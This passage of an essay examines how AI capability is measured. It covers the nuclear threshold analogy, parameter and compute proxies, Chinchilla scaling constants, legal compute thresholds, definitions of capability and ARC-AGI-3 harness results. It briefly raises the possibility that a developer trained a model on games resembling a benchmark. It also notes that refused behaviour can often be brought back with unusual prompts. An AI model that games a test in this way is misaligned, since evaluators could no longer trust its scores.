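Defenders of the nuclear analogy can reply that they never meant the multiples literally. They may be using the analogy to illustrate a threshold, a point at which a little more of something produces a completely different result. A piece of bomb-grade uranium, for example, can sustain a chain reaction only if it is large enough.

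When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads to *k*^*n* splits in the *n*th round. By the thousandth round, the reaction has almost died out if *k* is 0.99, but there are about 21,000 splits in that round if *k* is 1.01. In a bomb, each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. A smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger piece of uranium, so *k* rises as the piece grows. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1.

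Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has used nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid AI progress. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is about critical mass. Making an AI system more intelligent might change little until the system could improve itself. Each improvement might then lead to the next, much faster than the system's developers could work.

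Grace warns readers not to confuse this with the jump in the power of explosives in the 1940s, which she attributes to a change of energy source. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but those were chemical. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and nothing in nature falls between the two. She sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

Grace argues that critical mass can explain only a tiny part of the jump, even though it made small, feeble nuclear weapons impossible. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had grown gradually stronger over those years, each year would still have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. I find no gap in this argument about the history of weapons, but it leaves open whether AI has a threshold of its own.

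The threshold analogy also supports the use of parameter counts less than it seems to. Whether a chain reaction takes off depends on more than the amount of material. The 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity device were too little to explode until conventional explosives compressed the metal, making it dense enough for *k* to pass 1. Similarly, an AI system might cross a threshold because of a better training method or better tools, with no extra parameters, while a much larger model might never reach it.

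Aschenbrenner's argument about superintelligence relies on a threshold of this kind. He expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. His critics' strongest points are that experiments would still need scarce computing power and that new ideas may become harder to find, either of which could prevent the acceleration from sustaining itself. Aschenbrenner thinks progress would accelerate anyway, but he expects a million times more research effort to speed it up only about tenfold, an estimate he considers conservative.

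People who compare AI with nuclear weapons to inform policy don't need multiples either. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, which helps anyone hoping to control them. Weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI requires advanced chips. They think the differences matter more, because many companies develop AI, the same system can serve peaceful and harmful ends, and software is easy to copy. None of these points depends on how powerful a particular model is.

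Legal limits can also work without a measure of power. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to report runs above 10^22 in advance. Nothing in its *Article IV* implies that a run at the higher threshold is 100 times as dangerous as one at the lower. Officials could change the thresholds, and they could pause a reported run below the ban if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. The draft's notes cite earlier arms-control agreements, including the 1991 START treaty, which set limits on the number of weapons rather than their explosive yield. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

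## Using parameter count and training compute as proxies

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of the one they care about. Parameter count and training compute are popular proxies for a language model's capability because people can obtain them without testing the model. A developer can state the compute of a training run before the run starts. Both numbers have some predictive value, but neither predicts capability well without much more information about the model.

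### What the counts predict directly

Parameter count predicts how much memory and arithmetic a model needs to run. The parameters must sit in memory while the model runs, and processing each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about a quarter of the memory and arithmetic of a 280-billion-parameter one to generate the same text.

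Training costs more, because working out how each parameter should change takes about four further operations per token. That gives a simple rule, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Multiplying a model's parameter count by its number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of its training compute in FLOP. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this rule with a detailed count of operations for six models and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

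Parameter count also predicts how many facts a model can hold. A model can't work out the year a minor university opened, so it has to store it. Research cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on famous and obscure facts. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

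### Gopher and Chinchilla

Training a language model mostly means improving its guesses about the next token. Researchers score the guesses by the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

Hoffmann and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a scaling law:

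*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute, but with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the training data.

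| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the 6*ND* rule, in FLOP | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for too little data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raised one penalty by 0.031 but allowed the team to lower the other by 0.088. The smaller model, Chinchilla, also did better on tests. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. GPT-3, which has two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla, scored 43.9%.

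Chinchilla may also have been helped by a better training algorithm, a slightly different mix of text, and a larger dataset that may have contained more of the test material. But its lead was wide and held on most of the tests the team tried. The formula doesn't predict the size of that lead. Chinchilla's predicted loss was less than 0.06 lower, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, another collection of tasks.

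Chinchilla changed how developers divided compute between model size and training data. OpenAI researchers had earlier advised that, for a tenfold increase in compute, developers make the model 5.5 times as large and the dataset only 1.8 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each. The usual summary of their advice is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so their parameter counts overstated their capability.

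### Doubts about the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the 2022 formula without the original data. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. The original constants fitted these points badly. They also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the 2022 team had trained Chinchilla on 20, a ratio supported by its other two methods.

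This happened for two reasons. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed, and the published paper had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28. Over a typical dataset, the rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, which bring the optimum back to about 20 tokens per parameter. With these constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, so the smaller model still has the lower loss, but the gap is less than half what the original constants gave.

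Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts reported for the 2022 models differ by up to 15.2% from the counts that a standard formula gives for the same designs. Yet the refitted optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. The advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data looks fairly reliable, at least to within a factor of two. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, for Gopher's compute budget, one of the 2022 methods gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters, while another method on a different dataset gives 73 billion.

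Forecasts for much larger models are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show one reason. They searched four published sets of training runs for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard fitting procedure misses the best fit, but on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

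### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has only some of its parameters active for any one token. Many of its layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It needs the memory of a 671-billion-parameter model but does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a model with 37 billion.

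The 6*ND* rule requires the active parameter count, because inactive parameters add no computation. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high.

Total parameters seem to matter more than active parameters for stored facts. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's test, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. According to a LessWrong re-analysis of Li's work, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the active counts fall between 10 and 40 billion, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation in scores. In an earlier version of the data, size estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.69 when based on active parameters and 1.49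 when based on total parameters, a much smaller difference.

### Capability per parameter

Newer models do more with fewer parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this is happening. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to match the model's test scores. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one case, a 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

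The direction of the trend is credible, but the rate is less reliable. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the curve must be extrapolated far to assign effective sizes to models of ordinary size. Density also rises when a developer trains a small model for longer. Many developers do this, going far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density by this measure would be almost 3, as much as the law predicts after five months of progress, without any improvement in method. The developer would have used 15 times the compute needed to train the same model on 1 trillion tokens.

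The densing law also fails for obscure facts. If it held, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The LessWrong re-analysis tried to disprove this finding using an earlier version of the data and failed. The two results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues had mostly measured reasoning, coding and academic knowledge. Better training can teach a small model to reason well, but the model can still store only a limited number of facts, and a single density figure per model hides this difference.

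### Reasoning at run time

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters performs about 7.4 × 10^12 operations to write a 100-token answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 100 times as many. Its parameter count and training compute are the same in both cases.

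Li's test shows that reasoning can have a considerable effect even on recall. Across 30 pairs of results with reasoning switched on and off, reasoning raised the score in 18, and the average change over all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, as much as the test's trend would predict from making a model 12 times larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, and Li attributes most such losses to models declining to answer more often. The gains vanished on the most obscure questions, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply ones it never stored.

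Further training can also change a model without changing its size. In November 2025, xAI's chief executive said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are both based on a 3-trillion-parameter model, according to Alan D. Thompson, who publishes estimates of model sizes. Additional training produced the Grok-4 upgrade, so parameter count can't distinguish the two.

### Guessing parameter counts that developers keep secret

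Estimates of secret parameter counts based on a model's speed and price, such as Erdil's for GPT-4o, can easily be off by a factor of two. Li proposed testing models on obscure facts instead. If open models show how scores on these questions rise with size, a closed model's score should indicate its approximate size.

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on Twitter. Two researchers reran Li's code for the LessWrong re-analysis and got about 1.5 trillion.

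Most of the difference comes from one scoring choice. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty and deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed wildly could score below zero on a tier. The code then raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This mainly helped small models, which guess more. Raising their scores flattened the trend line, so each extra point of accuracy implied a larger increase in size. A gain of 10 percentage points meant 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor at zero, compared with 2.3 times in the corrected analysis. Changing the floor alone moved one estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion.

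The two researchers also removed 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including some about a researcher who shared a name with another. They found other kinds of ambiguity that they could not filter out automatically. For instance, one question in Li's set is about when Oxford was founded, but teaching there began long before the university received its charter.

The 1.5 trillion figure may still be wrong. A commenter pointed out that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that removing the floor made the method worse at predicting the sizes of open models. Results on models of known size are mixed. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters, but the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. For DeepSeek-V3, both estimates were within 20% of the true size.

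In reply, Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different reasonable settings, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The largest open model used for calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, so any estimate much above that is an extrapolation.

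The method does better as a rough guide to size. The revised paper estimates about 2 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, a third below the 3 trillion that xAI disclosed and well inside the stated range. But the method can underestimate the size of models that are cautious about answering. Its estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters at version 4.5 to 236 billion at version 4.8, and Li thinks this is because the later versions refuse to answer more often.

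### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for better methods by expressing their gains as additional compute. Suppose a new method reaches a certain loss with 10^24 FLOP, and an older reference method would have needed 10^25. The new run then has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute it used.

This is a proper ratio. For reaching that loss, the new method helps a developer as much as having ten times as many chips. But the ratio holds only for one reference method, one measure of performance and one level of that measure.

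Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla shows how much the choice of reference matters. We can use the loss formula to estimate how much compute Gopher's approach would need to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. One version of that approach keeps the data at 300 billion tokens and adds only parameters. Another increases both, keeping Gopher's ratio of data to parameters. The table gives the compute required for each version, as a multiple of Chinchilla's.

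| Constants | Data fixed at 300 billion tokens | Gopher's ratio of data to parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | No amount is enough | 3.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | About 370 | 3.0 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Every cell compares the same two trained models, but Chinchilla's advantage ranges from a factor of two to a gap that no multiple can express. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on only Gopher's data would fall just short of Chinchilla. A claim about effective compute should therefore include the reference method, the performance measure and the range over which the comparison has been tested.

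One multiplier can't describe every skill, either. Li's results suggest that recent methods have done little or nothing to reduce the number of parameters needed to recall obscure facts, though they have clearly improved reasoning. Even a reliable multiplier measures only the resources older methods would need to match a capability. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold increase, for example, describes the compute needed to reproduce the newer model with the older methods.

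### Is intelligence the logarithm of resources?

In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

This is a sensible warning about budgets, since developers have generally had to multiply their spending to keep getting noticeable improvements. But it is also a claim that certain steps in intelligence are equal, which requires measuring intelligence on an interval scale.

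The loss formula makes the difficulty concrete. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and with compute divided optimally between size and data, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss (the part above *E*) by about a third. Suppose a model starts with an avoidable loss of 0.30. There are several ways to turn that number into a score:

| Compute | Avoidable loss, *x* | −ln(*x*) | 1/*x* |
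|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

With each step, the reductions in avoidable loss get smaller, the gains in −ln(*x*) stay equal, and the gains in 1/*x* get larger. All three scores rank the models identically. If intelligence is defined as −ln(*x*), Altman is exactly right, but only because of that definition.

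In Li's results, the share of facts recalled rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of model size. This looks like better evidence, but the test's design helps to produce the line. Li set the difficulty tiers using models whose sizes rise in large multiples (0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters) and gave every tier equal weight. Each tier's score follows an S-shaped curve, and Li notes that the average of seven such curves, each shifted along from the last, is close to a straight line. The line would have bent if half the questions had come from one tier.

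Li also offers an explanation for the logarithm that doesn't depend on the test. A few facts appear on the web very often and most appear rarely, with frequency falling in a regular pattern, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. With an argument like this, the logarithm could count as a finding about factual memory, though not about intelligence in general.

Testing the broader claim would require defining the intelligence scale without reference to compute, then showing that new models fall on the predicted line. Several independently designed scales would also have to agree. The claim combines the resources used to train a model with those used to run it, so it needs a way to convert between them, and that conversion may depend on the task. A tenfold longer chain of reasoning may help a great deal in mathematics but not with recalling a fact the model never learned.

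### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute more modestly, to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

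California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those from later rounds of training. The act places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that training a 280-billion-parameter model on the optimal amount of data would take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A 1-trillion-parameter model would take 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American one.

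The main argument for these thresholds is that compute is available early and an inspector can check it. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Before it has a model to test, the developer knows that the run will cross the EU compute threshold. An inspector can check the compute figure against records of chips and electricity, and it is harder for a developer to hide thousands of chips than to make a model do badly on a test. The threshold also spares the great majority of developers, who never train anything nearly so large. If crossing it leads only to closer examination, a false alarm does little harm.

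The argument against compute thresholds is that they can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its day, but its training used only about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given skill. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and reasoning at run time adds capability that training compute doesn't measure. A badly trained model can also exceed the threshold and be useless.

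Compute is also much easier for an inspector to check than for the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's training text in the top category, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Combining 10 trillion tokens with the low and high guesses at the model's size gives training compute of 9 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, one below the American threshold and one above it. Even that range depends on assuming that every parameter is active and that the training text barely exceeded 10 trillion tokens.

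On balance the thresholds are defensible as a filter, provided that regulators can also apply the rules to models below them, as the EU's can. But they will be hard to keep up to date. If lawmakers leave a threshold where it is, more and more unremarkable models will exceed it as budgets grow. If they raise it, better methods will let developers build models that fall below it but are as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

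## Defining the capability to be measured

Measuring what a model can do requires first deciding what counts as being able to do it, and researchers have decided this in very different ways. Two people can agree on every answer a model gave and still report different capabilities, because one counts refusals as failures or allows the model more help.

### What a model would do if it tried

Suppose a chatbot answers 54 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines the other 40. Its performance is 54%. But it was right on 90% of the questions it attempted, which may be a better guide to what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

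Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build a definition on this difference. They adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions.

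They propose testing this by changing the question. The answer should change if the change matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, it should answer 58 when the first number becomes 24, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer to the original question was not evidence that it can add.

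Something similar happens in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as predicting that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises, and its scores dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

The definition also accounts for refusals. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries. An unusual prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back. A score of zero on a test for dangerous capabilities could therefore mean that the model can't do the task or only that it usually refuses.

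Leaving out the refusals can also mislead. If the chatbot declined the 40 hardest questions, 90% overstates its ability, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. They also admit that if training left no prompt that could ever get a model to attempt a task, the definition might still credit the model with the ability, though most people would say it had lost it.

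### Prompts, tools and budgets

A language model is a function that assigns scores to possible next tokens. To get an answer from it, someone has to write a prompt, choose a rule for picking tokens and perhaps connect the model to other software. Harding and Sharadin treat these choices as part of the test conditions. They would adjust them for each model and compare the models at their best, since a prompt that helps one model may hinder another.

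HELM, a large evaluation project, used the same prompts for every model because it considered prompts part of how users behave. That is reasonable for predicting what people will get if they don't tailor their prompts, but poorly suited to finding out what a determined expert could get, which is usually what matters for safety.

Comparing models at their best requires a limit on spending. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 95% for 300. Whether the model "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts someone will pay for. Harding and Sharadin's general definition sets no budget, though they also allow narrower claims about what a model can do in the setting where people will use it. A buyer needs these narrower claims,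 such as that a model with a code editor and $50 per bug fixes 80% of the bugs in a company's software.

### Universal intelligence

Other researchers have tried to define ability at all tasks at once. The best-known attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

An agent, π, is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze or a game of chess. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would collect in that environment on average. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

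The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with each extra bit of program length. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so reward in the first counts 128 times as much.

Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally, as Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). Favouring simple environments also rewards agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest explanation of what they have seen. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that this biases the measure towards agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments need a program of more than 100 bits, which gives each of them a weight below 10^−30.

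Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates each environment. To be sure of that length, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the measure's two major limitations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the formula "only a theoretical definition" and tries to estimate it.

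An estimate would be good enough if there were a definite value to estimate, but there isn't one, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for long programs, but the weights here depend exponentially on complexity, so a change of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

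Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On the first machine the maze has a 2-bit program and the card game a 5-bit one, and on the second machine these lengths are swapped.

| | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.231 | 0.100 |
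| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.078 | 0.209 |

Agent A is more than twice as intelligent as B on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, though neither agent has changed.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score if its design and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any strategy that a computer can follow can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For instance, the shortest program on the chosen machine could describe a world that gives full reward for repeating a single action forever. An agent that only repeated that action would then score near the maximum.

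Legg and Hutter had suggested that researchers could agree on a criterion for choosing the machine, such as having the fewest possible states, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the suggestion. Everyone would then get the same scores, much as agreeing on mercury would have given everyone the same temperatures, but this wouldn't show that the agreed ranking was right. The formula is still useful for proving theorems about ideal agents, though it doesn't give even an ordinal scale for real systems until someone has chosen the machine.

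### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. For a single task, the core of his formula is:

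generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has taken in since. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His full formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

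The ARC-AGI tests are designed to control for priors and experience rather than measure them. The tasks require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, and they are meant to be new to every test-taker. In the first two versions, the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a static puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal as well as the rules.

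Its scoring puts efficiency into the number itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

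A total on this scale is easy to misread. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human, or from one that matched the human on levels worth 62.7% of the marks and failed all the others. The choice to square efficiency also widens the gaps between scores. If two models finish every level at a constant efficiency and score 62.7% and 7.8%, the first has eight times the score, but the second takes only 2.8 times as many actions as the first.

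The score also covers less than Chollet's definition because it counts actions in the game but ignores what the model took in during training, which belongs in his denominator. This became an issue in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, credited better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. One would expect this if part of the gain was skill at a familiar kind of game, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

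### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference lay in the harness, the software around the model during the test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories, a feature known as compaction. Astra also has a setting for how much it reasons before it acts:

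| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The benefit of reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points with one harness and almost nothing with another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off. In every comparison, the higher-scoring run also cost less.

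OpenAI had argued for different settings before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's results for Astra support it.

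Allowing any harness would go too far the other way. The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill in the first result came from the people who wrote the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost.

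By Harding and Sharadin's definition, 99.9% better represents Astra's capability at these games, because the model achieved it under favourable conditions that don't give away the answers. The right score for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize has tested only in the Standard harness is 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted doing this. That comparison makes Astra's score nearly 13 times as high as Sol's, but it is 8 times as high when both models use the Standard harness. Each score describes a system made up of a model, a harness and a reasoning setting.

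ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while each of Astra's full test runs cost thousands of dollars.

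The two scores still stood at the end of October 2026. The news site EconoTimes noted at the time that neither score settles whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

### A checklist of human abilities

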